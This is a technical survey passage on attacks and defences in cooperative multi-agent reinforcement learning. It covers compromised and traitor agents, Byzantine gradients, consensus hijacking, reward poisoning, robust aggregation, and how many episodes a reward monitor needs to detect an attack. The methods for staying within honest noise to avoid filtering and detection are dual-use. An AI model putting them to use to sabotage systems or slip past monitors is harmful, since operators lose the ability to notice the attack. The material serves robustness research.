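In the paper's headline result, attacks on a single agent cut the team reward by between 33% and 89.6%. The strategically timed attack, with every action altered, cut it by about 33% in navigation, 85% to 86.6% in deception and 84% to 89.6% in StarCraft. These percentages are not comparable between environments because each has its own reward scale. In navigation, the attack cut the reward by about 33% but the number of landmarks covered by 65%.

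Attackers without access did about as much damage as those with it when they attacked at full rate. They recorded the agents at work, inferred a reward function from the records and trained networks to imitate the policies and the environment.

Liu and colleagues attribute the strength of the strategically timed attack to its choice of moments. That can explain its advantage at low rates, but not at full rate, when it attacks at every step. In physical deception, the reward-minimising attacker did worse than the timed one, which follows a rule of thumb. With the same access, a perfectly trained reward-minimising attacker would reduce the reward at least as much, so its training must have fallen short. Reducing the attacker's task to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem does not guarantee that an algorithm will solve it.

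The StarCraft result is weak evidence of influence, because losing one of three marines is enough to defeat the team. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disabled one randomly chosen unit of a QMIX team on the same map, and the team's win rate fell from 96% to zero.

In navigation, part of the drop must have come from the attacked agent's influence on its teammates. One agent can cover at most one landmark at a time, so losing its contribution could at worst reduce the average number covered from 1.61 to 0.61. All four attacks pushed the average below 0.61, so the two untouched teammates must also have covered fewer landmarks. Even the random attack did this, so an attack does not have to be clever to disrupt teammates.

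Recordings of the counterfactual attack show how one agent's perturbed actions can disrupt a teammate's. The compromised agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached another one. The teammate then stopped between the two empty landmarks and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In StarCraft, the compromised marine sometimes lured a teammate into starting the fight and then ran away.

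In physical deception, by contrast, the teammate kept to the target when the compromised agent left its position. Liu and colleagues criticise the team for not responding. Ignoring teammates makes an agent harder to mislead but also unable to cover for them.

### Influence as a weapon

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack in which one agent influences the rest of the team. The attacker controls that agent but cannot choose which one it is, and it cannot tamper with the victims' observations or see their parameters. It sees the full state while it trains in a simulator, but after deployment it has only its own agent's observations. It can affect the victims only by taking actions that the rules allow, the results of which the victims then see.

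The attack needs a measure of influence. A natural candidate is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the adversary's action $a_i$ and victim $j$'s next action $a_j^{+}$, it is

$$H(a_j^{+} \mid s, \mathbf{a}_V) - H(a_j^{+} \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_V),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\mathbf{a}_V$ is the victims' current actions. But mutual information runs in both directions. The victims' policies are fixed and the adversary's is not, so the easiest way for the adversary to raise the score is to match its own action to what a victim will do anyway. That makes the second term small and changes nobody's behaviour.

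Li and colleagues therefore keep only the first term, in which the adversary's action is averaged out. This avoids the earlier problem, but the term can give the same score to a victim that the adversary controls and one that it doesn't influence. Suppose a victim goes left whenever the adversary goes north and right whenever it goes south, and the adversary does each half the time. Averaged over the adversary's actions, the victim's direction is maximally uncertain. A victim that ignores the adversary and tosses a coin to choose between left and right gets the same score.

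The full attack aims for specific harmful actions rather than uncertainty. A second learner picks a target action for each victim, and a prediction network estimates what each victim will do next. The adversary's reward is the team's losses plus a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for moving the victims' expected actions towards their targets. The second learner adjusts the targets to how much the adversary can influence each victim. In one battle, it set definite targets for two victims that the adversary could sway and vaguer ones for a victim that hardly responded.

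The attack was the strongest of five in ten of twelve tests, which comprised six SMAC battles and six tasks with simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents. Three of the other attacks were adapted from attacks on a single opponent, and the fourth from an attack on a team's observations. A test on a simulated running robot also confirmed the concern about two-way influence: the version with ordinary mutual information did worse than an adversary that simply minimised the team's reward.

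In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the adversary drew some teammates north while others went straight for the enemy. The team arrived in two groups, and the first died before the second could help. The survivors also spread their fire over many enemies instead of killing them one at a time. The adversary changed how its teammates fought more than a unit that only hides could.

Li and colleagues then tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots in an indoor arena. To their knowledge, this was the first real-world test of such an adversary. The robots start scattered and must gather in one place, while the adversary's reward is the distance between the robots. All the policies, including the adversary's, were trained in simulation and stayed fixed. Li and colleagues ran each attack ten times.

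The new attack scored 5.43 higher on average than the best alternative, a statistically significant difference. Photographs of the final positions show only direct loss under the other attacks, with the adversary driving away and the nine victims gathering as usual. Under the new attack, one victim left the group and joined the adversary. A single robot can therefore mislead a teammate through its movements alone, though the other eight victims in the photographed trial still gathered.

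### Adding a traitor

An attacker can also add an agent to the team instead of taking one over. In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) study such "traitor" agents in SMAC. They train six or eight marines to beat an equal number of enemies, then freeze the marines' policies and add one or more traitors to their side. The traitors cannot shoot the marines but can collide with them and block their way. The traitors' reward is the negative of the team's.

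This arrangement removes most of the direct loss, since all the original members are still there. If the team now loses more often, the traitors must be confusing the original members or physically obstructing them.

Traitors learn slowly because a small collision is hard to connect with a defeat much later. Chen and colleagues therefore add a bonus for driving the team into unfamiliar states. One network gives each state a fixed random code, and another learns to predict the codes of the states it has seen. A large prediction error $\Phi(s)$ means the state is new. The bonus is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the discounted change in novelty. Over an episode these changes largely cancel, so the bonus speeds up exploration without changing which traitor policy is best. In several SMAC battles, the method did at least as much harm as the alternatives.

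### Hitting the agents that come to help

Teammates can often limit the damage from a brief attack on one agent. If a SMAC unit makes a bad move, others may heal it or step in front of it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this response. It changes one randomly chosen agent's action for one step, then changes the actions of the agents most likely to help it for three more steps.

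The attacker finds the likely helpers by using QMIX's own method of training. It computes how much the first bad action reduced the team's estimated value,

$$\Delta Q = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}'),$$

where $\mathbf{a}'$ is the joint action after the attack. It then works out how one learning step in response to $\Delta Q$ would change each teammate's own Q-values. Finally, it turns the old and new Q-values into action probabilities and selects the agents for which the two differ most. This is a prediction of who would react, based on a value estimate that can be unreliable when an agent misbehaves. The calculation does not check whether the selected agents actually help.

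The attacker uses a network trained on past battles to predict the next states and decide when to attack, favouring starting points from which the estimated value would fall most over the whole sequence.

Over six SMAC battles, an ordinary QMIX team won 98.7% of the time undisturbed, 78.6% under random attacks, 69.6% under EGA and 39.4% under Wolfpack. EGA is a set of separately trained attackers that each strike one agent at a time. In the battle with eight marines a side, Wolfpack alters at most ten actions in the whole battle, one in the first step and three in each of the next three steps. It reduced the win rate there from 97.6% to 11.4%, while EGA reduced it to 71.2%.

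Part of the gap arises because Wolfpack alters several agents' actions at once and EGA does not. The choice of agents also mattered, since the attack was weaker when Lee, Hwang and colleagues hit the same number of agents but picked those closest to the first victim instead of the predicted helpers. However, EGA was the stronger attack in a battle of three ranged units against three melee fighters, where the team won 72.4% of the time under EGA and 84.4% under Wolfpack.

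In one recorded battle, the attack began at step 6 and hit the helping agents until step 9, and the whole team died. A team trained against Wolfpack survived the same sequence because agents that weren't under attack moved in to protect those that were.

### Cutting the ties between agents

The attacks of Liu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues try to use a compromised agent's influence. Lee, Kang and colleagues do the reverse and try to remove the influence that agents normally have on each other. Their attack splits the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and measures the dependence between them as

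$$I(\mathbf{o}'_{G_1}; \mathbf{a}_{G_2} \mid \mathbf{a}_{G_1}, \mathbf{h}) + I(\mathbf{a}_{G_1}; \mathbf{a}_{G_2} \mid \mathbf{h}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\mathbf{o}'_{G_1}$ is what the first group observes next. The first term is large if the second group's actions affect what the first group sees, and the second is large if the two groups coordinate their actions.

The attack reduces each term separately. It reduces the first by setting to zero the readings that carry the most information about the other group. When the split separates one marine from the other seven, this zeroes 35 of that marine's 80 readings, and nearly all of those 35 describe its teammates. The attack reduces the second term by replacing the first group's actions with those that depend least on what the other group is doing.

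This calculation does not use team value, so the interaction-breaking attack does not depend on QMIX's unreliable estimates for bad actions. Other attacks that rely on those estimates often make units move back and forth with little effect. The interaction-breaking attack consistently made marines retreat from the fight and made a medical unit leave the soldiers it should have been healing.

The table shows how often ordinary QMIX teams won in the tests by Lee, Kang and colleagues.

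| Team | Undisturbed | One unit disabled | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 96.0% | 0% | 62.5% | 38.8% | 0% |
| 3 ranged units | 99.2% | 5.2% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 6.2% |
| 5 mixed units | 97.6% | 0% | 53.8% | 39.2% | 3.1% |
| 8 marines | 92.8% | 13.3% | 70.8% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| 9 mixed units | 98.8% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 52.7% | 18.8% |
| 10 mixed units | 98.6% | 51.0% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 0% |

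The interaction-breaking attack did the most damage on every map, but it was also allowed to replace many actions. In the three smallest teams, it replaced one unit's action at every step, and the results were almost the same as those from disabling one unit. Broken interactions between units therefore explain little of the damage in those teams beyond the direct loss of that unit.

The two largest teams are more informative. The team of nine won 80.8% of its battles without one member, but only 18.8% under the interaction-breaking attack. That attack replaced the actions of up to four units in a quarter of the steps. This averages at most one altered action per step, about as much as losing one unit. The rest of the damage could come from the masked readings, more harmful replacement actions or both. The tests on these teams always masked readings and replaced actions together, so they do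 not show which mattered more.

The column for disabled units also shows how well teammates compensate. Eight marines did far worse without one member than nine mixed units did, but larger teams do not always compensate better. With two units missing, the team of nine won 35.4% of its games and the team of ten won only 1%.

Losing a unit does not always decide the battle by itself. After training against the interaction-breaking attack, the eight marines won 87% of battles with one of them disabled, and the three ranged units won 93.5%. The ordinary teams evidently lost many winnable battles because the remaining agents did not adjust. The three marines won only 25% even after the special training, so the missing firepower probably mattered more for them.

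### False observations and altered actions together

An attacker with access to both an agent's sensors and its motors can combine the two kinds of attack. The interaction-breaking attack makes drastic changes, removing whole groups of readings and replacing one action with another. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) study small changes to readings and actions in tasks with continuous actions, where an attacker can nudge an action instead of replacing it.

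Their method needs the team's actor and critic networks. At each step, it first shifts the readings of randomly chosen agents by up to 0.02 per reading. It then takes the actions that result and shifts them by up to 0.05. Both phases follow the gradient of

$$-\alpha Q + \beta \, \lVert a' - a \rVert_2,$$

where $a$ is the original action and $a'$ the altered one. Increasing this quantity lowers the critic's estimate of value and moves the action away from the original. The weights are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$. The second term guards against errors in the critic, and in most tests the combination worked better than either term alone.

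The tests used two hunting games, one with three agents chasing one prey and one with six agents chasing two. The teams learned with MADDPG or a related algorithm, FACMAC. The largest drop in an undefended team's average reward was 9.9%, from 194.7 to 175.4, when all three agents in a FACMAC team were attacked. When one agent in that team was attacked at a time, the reward fell by 5.2%. In the other undefended teams, it fell by between 0.5% and 5.4%. These losses are modest compared with the variation between episodes, as the standard deviation of the reward was often at least half the average.

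The combined attack did more harm than either of its halves in ten of twelve settings. Guo and colleagues interpret this as synergy, but the combined attack could change both readings and actions, while each half could change only one. In the strongest case, random noise in both was nearly as harmful, bringing the reward to 177.2. The gap of 1.8 could easily be chance, since each average comes from 2,500 episodes with a standard deviation of about 90.

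Another test on the same team held the total budget constant and varied the split between readings and actions. A combined attack with 0.03 for readings and 0.03 for actions did about as much harm as an attack on actions alone with 0.08 or an attack on readings alone with 0.04. For this team, attacking the sensors therefore did more harm per unit of budget than attacking the motors. Guo and colleagues consider the combined attack stealthier because no single value changes by more than 0.03, but they did not test it against a detector.

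## How can gradient-based learning fail?

The attacks described so far mostly target trained teams. Training can also fail, with or without an attacker, leaving the team with bad policies even if every sensor and motor works.

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, give the standard policy-gradient update. For agent $i$ in a team, with policy parameters $\theta_i$, it becomes

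$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} R(\tau_b) \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}),$$

where $B$ is the number of recorded episodes, $R(\tau_b)$ is the return of episode $b$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Multiplying it by the return reinforces the actions taken in good episodes more than those taken in bad ones.

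A gradient update can fail without an attacker, either because an agent's return depends on what its teammates did or because following the correct gradient leads to a poor policy. An attacker can also make it fail by falsifying the returns or replacing the gradient itself.

### Noise from teammates

The climbing game is a standard test problem with two agents, three actions each and no state. Both agents receive the reward in the table.

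| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

Early in training, agents explore by acting almost at random. An agent that plays A against a random partner gets 11, −30 or 0, with a standard deviation of 17.3. Nothing in the environment is random, so all the noise comes from the partner. The agent would have to try each action about 5,400 times for the difference between A's and B's average rewards to equal two standard errors.

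The averages also change as the partner learns. Action b is worth −5.67 against a random partner, 6 against one that has settled on c, 7 against one that plays b and −30 against one that plays a. The environment is therefore non-stationary from the agent's point of view, and earlier experience may no longer reflect how the partner behaves.

Larger teams make the noise worse. If $n$ agents contribute independently and equally to the variation in a shared reward, each agent causes only $1/n$ of the variation it learns from.

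### A correct gradient that leads to 7

More data would remove the noise, but it would not lead the agents to the reward of 11. Suppose each agent has one parameter per action and picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. If both agents start by choosing uniformly at random, the first agent's exact gradient is −0.96 for A, −0.74 for B and +1.70 for C. The partner's gradient is also largest for c. Neither C nor c can lead to −30, so the agents move towards this pair and away from the two actions that together give 11.

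At C and c they earn 5. The first agent can improve this to 6 by switching to B, and the partner can then improve it to 7 by switching to b. The improvement stops there because the team gets −30 if the first agent alone tries A or the partner alone tries a. They would have to switch at the same time to avoid this loss. If the partner chooses only between a and b, A is better than B for the first agent only when the partner plays a more than 47% of the time.

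An algorithm that kept a separate value for each of the nine joint actions would find the 11 after trying them all. But ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state.

### Opposed objectives

A shared reward at least means that the agents never pull against each other. Training a team against a simulated attacker is a min-max problem, in which one side tries to raise a quantity that the other tries to lower. The simplest example is $f(x, y) = xy$, where one player controls $x$ and wants $f$ small, and the other controls $y$ and wants it large. If both take a gradient step at the same time, then

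$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

The equilibrium is at $(0, 0)$, but every step takes the players further from it. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of 145 after a thousand steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. If the players take turns updating, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

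Adding a little curvature makes the players spiral inwards instead. With $f = xy + 0.05x^2 - 0.05y^2$ and the same step size, they cover more than 99% of the distance to the equilibrium in a thousand steps.

### Where convergence is assured

When all agents share the objective $J$, their gradients are the parts of one gradient $\nabla J$. If this gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ and the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, each exact step raises $J$ by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$. Because $J$ has an upper limit, the gradient must tend to zero, so the agents cannot cycle. However, the gradient is also zero at suboptimal points such as the 7 in the climbing game. Fan and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for noisy gradients, that the expected squared gradient becomes small, but a better solution may still exist elsewhere.

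Stronger results need more restrictive settings. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) builds on QD-learning, an older algorithm in which agents with private costs exchange Q-values and all converge to the optimal values with probability one. QD-learning stores a value for every state-action pair, and it requires each agent to see the full state and every pair to occur infinitely often.

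No comparable guarantee covers general games, as the $xy$ example shows. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-studied exception, the class of strictly monotone games. In these games, if each player's change in action between any two different combinations of actions is multiplied by the change in that player's own gradient, the products always add up to a negative number. Such a game has exactly one equilibrium, and several algorithms reach it at a known rate. The $xy$ game narrowly fails the condition because its sum is exactly zero. Adding the small curvature terms makes the sum negative.

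### One false gradient in ten

Ten agents train copies of the same policy and send their gradients to a server, which averages them. For one parameter, nine agents report +1 and a compromised agent reports −11. The mean is $(9 - 11)/10 = -0.2$, so the server lowers a parameter that it should raise. Any report below −9 would make the mean negative. An attacker who knows the other reports can produce any average, and Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues base an attack on this calculation in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*.

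Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme values can hardly move.

| Rule | How it combines the reports | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds them up and divides by their number | −0.2 |
| Median | Takes the middle value, separately for each parameter | +1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the $H$ highest and $H$ lowest values and averages the rest | +1 with $H = 1$ |
| Medoid | Picks the reported vector with the smallest total distance to the others | +1 |
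| Soft-medoid | Averages all vectors, with weights that fall exponentially with total distance | Almost exactly +1 |

This example is easy because the honest agents agree perfectly. If noise instead spreads their nine reports evenly from −1 to 3, still with a mean of 1, the median and the trimmed mean both give 0.75 when the attacker reports −11. They also give 0.75 when it reports −1, which an honest agent could have sent. The attacker therefore gains nothing from the more extreme report, which would stand out.

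A reduction of 0.25 hardly matters while the true gradient is 1, but near the end of training it can reverse learning. If the honest mean has fallen to 0.2 with the same spread, for example, both rules give −0.05. Learning therefore stalls where the true gradient is 0.25, short of the optimum. This is why many guarantees for robust aggregation cover convergence only to a neighbourhood of the attack-free solution.

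Bhowmick and colleagues prove that the medoid and soft-medoid stay bounded, however extreme the false reports, as long as healthy agents outnumber attacked ones in a neighbourhood. In their tests, eight agents learned the same simulated control task in separate environments and shared parameters with neighbours. The soft-medoid earned the highest average reward both without an attack and under two attacks, one designed against the mean and one against the median. The tests targeted an agent with a neighbourhood of three, counting itself. Four of the eight agents had a neighbourhood of only two, so the guarantee would not cover them if their one neighbour were attacked.

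### Faulty agents in federated learning

Fan and colleagues study federated reinforcement learning, in which agents send gradients to a trusted server and keep their raw experience private. Unlike the warehouse robots, each agent works in its own copy of the environment, and the agents cooperate only by learning one policy together.

Their filter assumes that every honest estimate lies within a distance $\sigma$ of the true gradient and that fewer than half the agents are faulty. Any two honest estimates are then at most $2\sigma$ apart. The server proceeds in three steps:

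1. It collects the gradients that lie within $2\sigma$ of more than half of all the gradients.
2. From these it picks the one closest to their mean.
3. It keeps every gradient within $2\sigma$ of that one and averages them.

The server keeps every honest gradient, and any false gradient it accepts is at most $3\sigma$ from the true gradient. It first tries a tighter radius, because averaging over many episodes brings honest estimates closer together. By the paper's formula, this radius could be about $0.96\sigma$ for ten agents with 100 episodes each. An attacker can thus hide only within the honest agents' noise, so reducing that noise both speeds up learning and makes the attacker easier to detect.

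To reach a squared gradient of $\epsilon$, each of $K$ agents needs a number of episodes of order

$$\epsilon^{-5/3}\left(K^{-2/3} + \alpha^{4/3}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the faulty share. More agents shrink the first term in the brackets but not the second. With ten agents and $\alpha = 0.3$ the two are about equal, ignoring hidden constants. With a thousand agents and the same faulty share, the second would be some twenty times the first.

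The experiments used ten agents, three of them faulty. Some faulty agents sent random vectors, some acted at random and reported gradients from the resulting episodes, and some sent the true gradient multiplied by −2.5. The last attack is barely strong enough to reverse a plain average, because $(7 - 3 \times 2.5)/10 = -0.05$. On a simulated running robot, all three faults made two ordinary methods do worse with ten agents than with one, and the agents acting at random stopped those methods from learning. With the filter, the ten agents did about as well as ten healthy ones. Attackers who knew the filter and aimed for a distance of $3\sigma$ made the result only slightly worse.

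*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a more damaging attack, called the Normalized attack. It was the only attack in the paper's tests that defeated an aggregation rule designed specifically for federated reinforcement learning. The paper also proposes a defence that trains an ensemble of policies instead of a single one. Under every attack tested, and with every robust aggregation rule, the ensemble's reward stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attacker.

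The trusted server is a single point of failure. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) removes the server by combining robust aggregation with a protocol that lets honest agents agree on a result even when some participants send false information.

### One agent that ignores the others

In consensus-based learning, the agents share an environment, but each observes only its own reward. They are trained to maximise the team's average reward without revealing their individual rewards. Each agent therefore keeps an estimate of the team's reward and a critic that estimates future return. At every step, it updates both using its own reward, then averages their parameters with those of its neighbours. Repeated averaging spreads information about every agent's rewards through the network.

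Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, show that one adversarial agent can take over this process by learning only from its own reward and sending out its parameters as usual, while ignoring those it receives. Suppose four honest agents hold the value 0, the fifth agent holds 10 and never changes, and each honest agent repeatedly averages all five values. The honest value rises to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and reaches 8.9 after ten rounds. In the full algorithm, the honest agents' own rewards pull their values back, but the step size of those updates shrinks over time while the averaging continues at full strength. The paper proves that all agents' estimates converge to those that fit the adversary's reward alone, and that their policies then locally maximise the adversary's objective.

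In the test, five agents on a six-by-six grid each had to reach their own target cell. All five did so after 200 training episodes without an adversary, but when an adversary was present, only the adversary reached its target. The estimated reward function converged in both cases, though more slowly under attack, so an operator who watched only for convergence would have seen nothing wrong. The adversary also doesn't need to send implausible values, because it learns its parameters in the normal way from a different reward.

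A follow-up, *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021), proposes a defence based on trimming. Each agent first uses the features of the current state to reduce each neighbour's parameter vector to a single number, the error that the neighbour appears to have corrected in its last step. The agent then drops up to $H$ values above its own and up to $H$ below, and averages the rest. The method trims these numbers rather than the individual parameters because an attacker could otherwise push selected parameters to the edge of the accepted range, and the resulting errors could add up.

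The proof allows at most $H$ Byzantine agents among each honest agent's neighbours and requires a $(2H+1)$-robust network. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside it. Five fully connected agents can tolerate one Byzantine agent, but four cannot. With five, the smaller of any two groups has at most two members, so each member has at least the required three neighbours outside the group.

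On a similar grid with five agents, Figura, Lin and colleagues compared $H = 0$ (no trimming) with $H = 1$. The adversary was greedy, faulty (sending constant parameters) or strategic (actively working against the others). Without trimming, the honest agents performed poorly against all three adversaries. With $H = 1$, they withstood all three, and trimming barely reduced their performance when no adversary was present. These tests used neural networks, but the proof covers only linear estimates.

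Even under the proof's conditions, the policies reach only a neighbourhood of a local optimum, and that optimum is relative to how the adversary behaves in the environment. Trimming protects the honest agents' estimates but cannot make a hostile robot do its share of the work.

### Honest agents that look faulty

The neighbourhood grows as the honest agents' rewards differ more. For example, five agents might have to choose between two routes. Route X is worth 10 to one agent and nothing to the others, an average of 2. Route Y is worth 1 to each. A trimmed mean with $H = 1$ drops the 10 and gives route X a value of 0, so the team takes route Y and gets half the reward it could have had, even though every report was honest. Keeping the 10 would not solve this, because an attacker could report the same number. As long as rewards are private, no calculation on the reports can distinguish an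 honest outlier from a well-chosen false report. Lee and Panagou note that learning the exact optimum is generally impossible when agents themselves may be Byzantine.

The median has a related weakness. If three honest agents report the gradients $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the median gradient for each parameter is zero and learning stops, while the mean would have raised all three parameters.

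If all honest agents receive the same reward, as they do in a Dec-POMDP, the neighbourhood in Figura, Lin and colleagues' result shrinks to a single point, and false messages can no longer bias the estimates. But the result assumes that each agent sees the full state and the team's reward, and such an agent could also learn the values without messages from other agents.

Practical systems are designed to tolerate honest differences between agents. In *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021), the defence wrongly marked an honest agent as a probable adversary at the start of training and later corrected the mistake. *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) replaces the fixed distance limit used in earlier filters with one that widens as local policies diverge. With two Byzantine participants out of five, this filter consistently identified the right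 number of honest ones. However, a wider limit also lets an attacker deviate further without being filtered out.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) avoids comparing some parts of its agents' networks. The agents run local power grids with different equipment, so their available actions differ. They share only the first part of their networks, which encodes the state, and keep private the parts that choose and evaluate actions. The server uses a Byzantine-resilient rule to combine the shared parts, because plain averaging is provably unsafe with even one adversarial participant.

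### Checking messages by a second route

If all agents are honest and an attacker can corrupt only the links between them, exact learning becomes possible again. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) let each agent forward its neighbours' messages, so that the same message arrives by several routes. The attacker may corrupt at most $F$ transmissions per step. An agent accepts a message only if it receives at least $r - F$ identical copies, where $r > 2F$. If $r$ routes exist, at least $r - F$ true copies always arrive, while the attacker can produce at most $F$ matching false ones, fewer than the $r - F$ required.

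With $F = 1$ and $r = 3$, an agent needs two matching copies to accept a message. Four fully connected agents meet the requirement, since each message arrives directly and through two relays. In a sparser network, every pair of agents must have either at least $r$ routes of one or two links between them or at most $r - 2F - 1$. Otherwise one agent might accept the other's messages but not have its own accepted, and some agents' rewards would count more than others'. Trimming causes the same imbalance, because each agent decides alone which values to drop.

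For linear estimates, Lee and Panagou prove that the parameters converge with probability one to the same values they would reach without an attack. Designers can check the network condition in polynomial time, whereas checking $(2F+1)$-robustness is generally intractable for large networks. The method adds network traffic, which in the earlier Q-learning version can grow with the square of the number of neighbours.

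The method does not protect against a compromised robot. If a robot computes false parameters and sends the same ones to all its neighbours, the copies match and the neighbours accept them. The stubborn agent described by Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta would pass this check.

### Poisoned rewards

Many teams train on a single machine and never exchange gradients, but an attacker can still corrupt the gradient through the data. In the update at the start of this section, a false return $R(\tau_b)$ reinforces the wrong actions even though every calculation is correct. QMIX trains every agent's network on a single team reward, so one false reward affects the whole team.

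*Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simpler setting without states. In each of $T$ rounds, $M$ agents each choose one of $K$ options with unknown average rewards, and they share everything they observe. The attacker wants them to choose a target option and falsifies the rewards of one agent. Whenever that agent tries another option, the attacker lowers its reward until the team's pooled average for that option falls clearly below the target's. All agents then choose the target in all but about $\log T$ rounds, even if it is the worst option. The total change to the rewards is of order $K \log T$, regardless of the number of agents.

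The attacker rarely has to intervene because agents soon stop trying the other options. But the attacker must see every agent's true rewards, and one falsified reward may have to outweigh the true rewards of all the agents that tried the same option in that round. In a large team, a simple check on the range of individual rewards might expose the falsified reward.

Differences between agents make robust aggregation harder, but they can help against this attack. Suppose the attacker's target is option 3 and a second agent has access only to options 1 and 2. That agent keeps choosing them and sharing their true rewards, so the attacker must keep falsifying rewards for as long as learning lasts. Zuo and colleagues prove that the total falsification required then grows in proportion to $T$.

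The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack on teams that learn from recorded data, in which the attacker uses linear programming to find the smallest changes to the rewards that make the attack succeed. However, Yao and colleagues cite a result that in certain multi-agent games, an attacker who falsifies only rewards or only actions cannot succeed with little tampering, even if they know everything.

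### Faster learning and greater vulnerability

Yao and colleagues found that algorithms which converge faster are more vulnerable to poisoning. Their result concerns non-cooperative games, in which each player learns to maximise its own utility, such as a market where competing firms decide how much to produce. The games are strongly monotone, which is a stricter version of the condition above, and each player sees only the utility it receives.

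The attacker falsifies the utility of one player, the victim, so that the victim's best action appears shifted by a fixed amount $\delta$. The victim changes its action, the other players adjust, and the game settles at a different equilibrium. Yao and colleagues add a correction term that makes the false utility equal the true one when the victim plays its shifted best response, so the attacker has to change almost nothing once the players have settled.

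A fast algorithm therefore helps the attacker, because the phase that requires the most falsification ends sooner. If the squared distance to equilibrium shrinks like $t^{-\alpha}$, the total falsification over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{1 - 2\alpha/3}$. The exponent is 0.89 for an algorithm with $\alpha = 1/6$ and 0.83 for a faster one with $\alpha = 1/4$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from about 215,000 to 100,000. Yao and colleagues show for two algorithms that a slower learning rate increases the corruption they can tolerate.

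In the market example, the shift that the theory guarantees shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of firms $n$ grows. The mathematics would also apply to a shared reward with a single, strongly curved peak, but not to the climbing game, where agents can settle at 7 or at 11.

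## Why may an attack not show in the team's reward?

The simplest way to notice these failures is to record the team return after every episode and raise an alarm when it drops. Zheng and colleagues argue that attacks on such teams are hard to detect partly because rewards are random. Whether this randomness can hide an attack depends mainly on how far the return falls, and a standard statistical test shows how large a drop must be to be detected.

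### How many episodes a monitor needs

Suppose an undisturbed team has a mean return $\mu$, and its returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation $s$. The operator knows both from a long record. The average of $n$ independent episodes then has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the monitor raises an alarm if this average falls below

$$\mu - z_1 \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The number $z_1$ sets the false positive rate. For a 1% rate, $z_1$ is 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time.

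If an attack lowers the mean return by $d$, the average centres on $\mu - d$ instead. For a 90% chance of an alarm, $\mu - d$ must lie at least $z_2 = 1.28$ standard deviations below the threshold. This requires $d \geq (z_1 + z_2)\,s/\sqrt{n}$, or

$$n \geq \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2 s^2}{d^2}.$$

With an assumed $s$ of 4, the formula gives these numbers:

| Fall in mean return | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
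| 0.5 | 834 |
| 1 | 209 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 4 | 14 |
| 10.6 | 2 |

The last row shows the fall from 20 to 9.4 that Lin and colleagues caused in 2020. The team they attacked had won almost every battle before the attack, so its returns probably varied by less than 4. If the operator has to estimate $s$ from the same few episodes, PNNL's *One-Sample t-Test Design*, a US national laboratory's guide to environmental sampling, adds $\frac{1}{2}z_1^2$ to the formula. The operator then needs about five episodes instead of two, which is still very few.

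Weak attacks are harder to detect from the reward. In the hunting games of Guo and colleagues, a monitor would need about 280 episodes to detect even the largest loss, a fall of 19.3 with a standard deviation of about 90. It would need about 1,000 episodes to detect the 5.2% loss from attacking one agent at a time.

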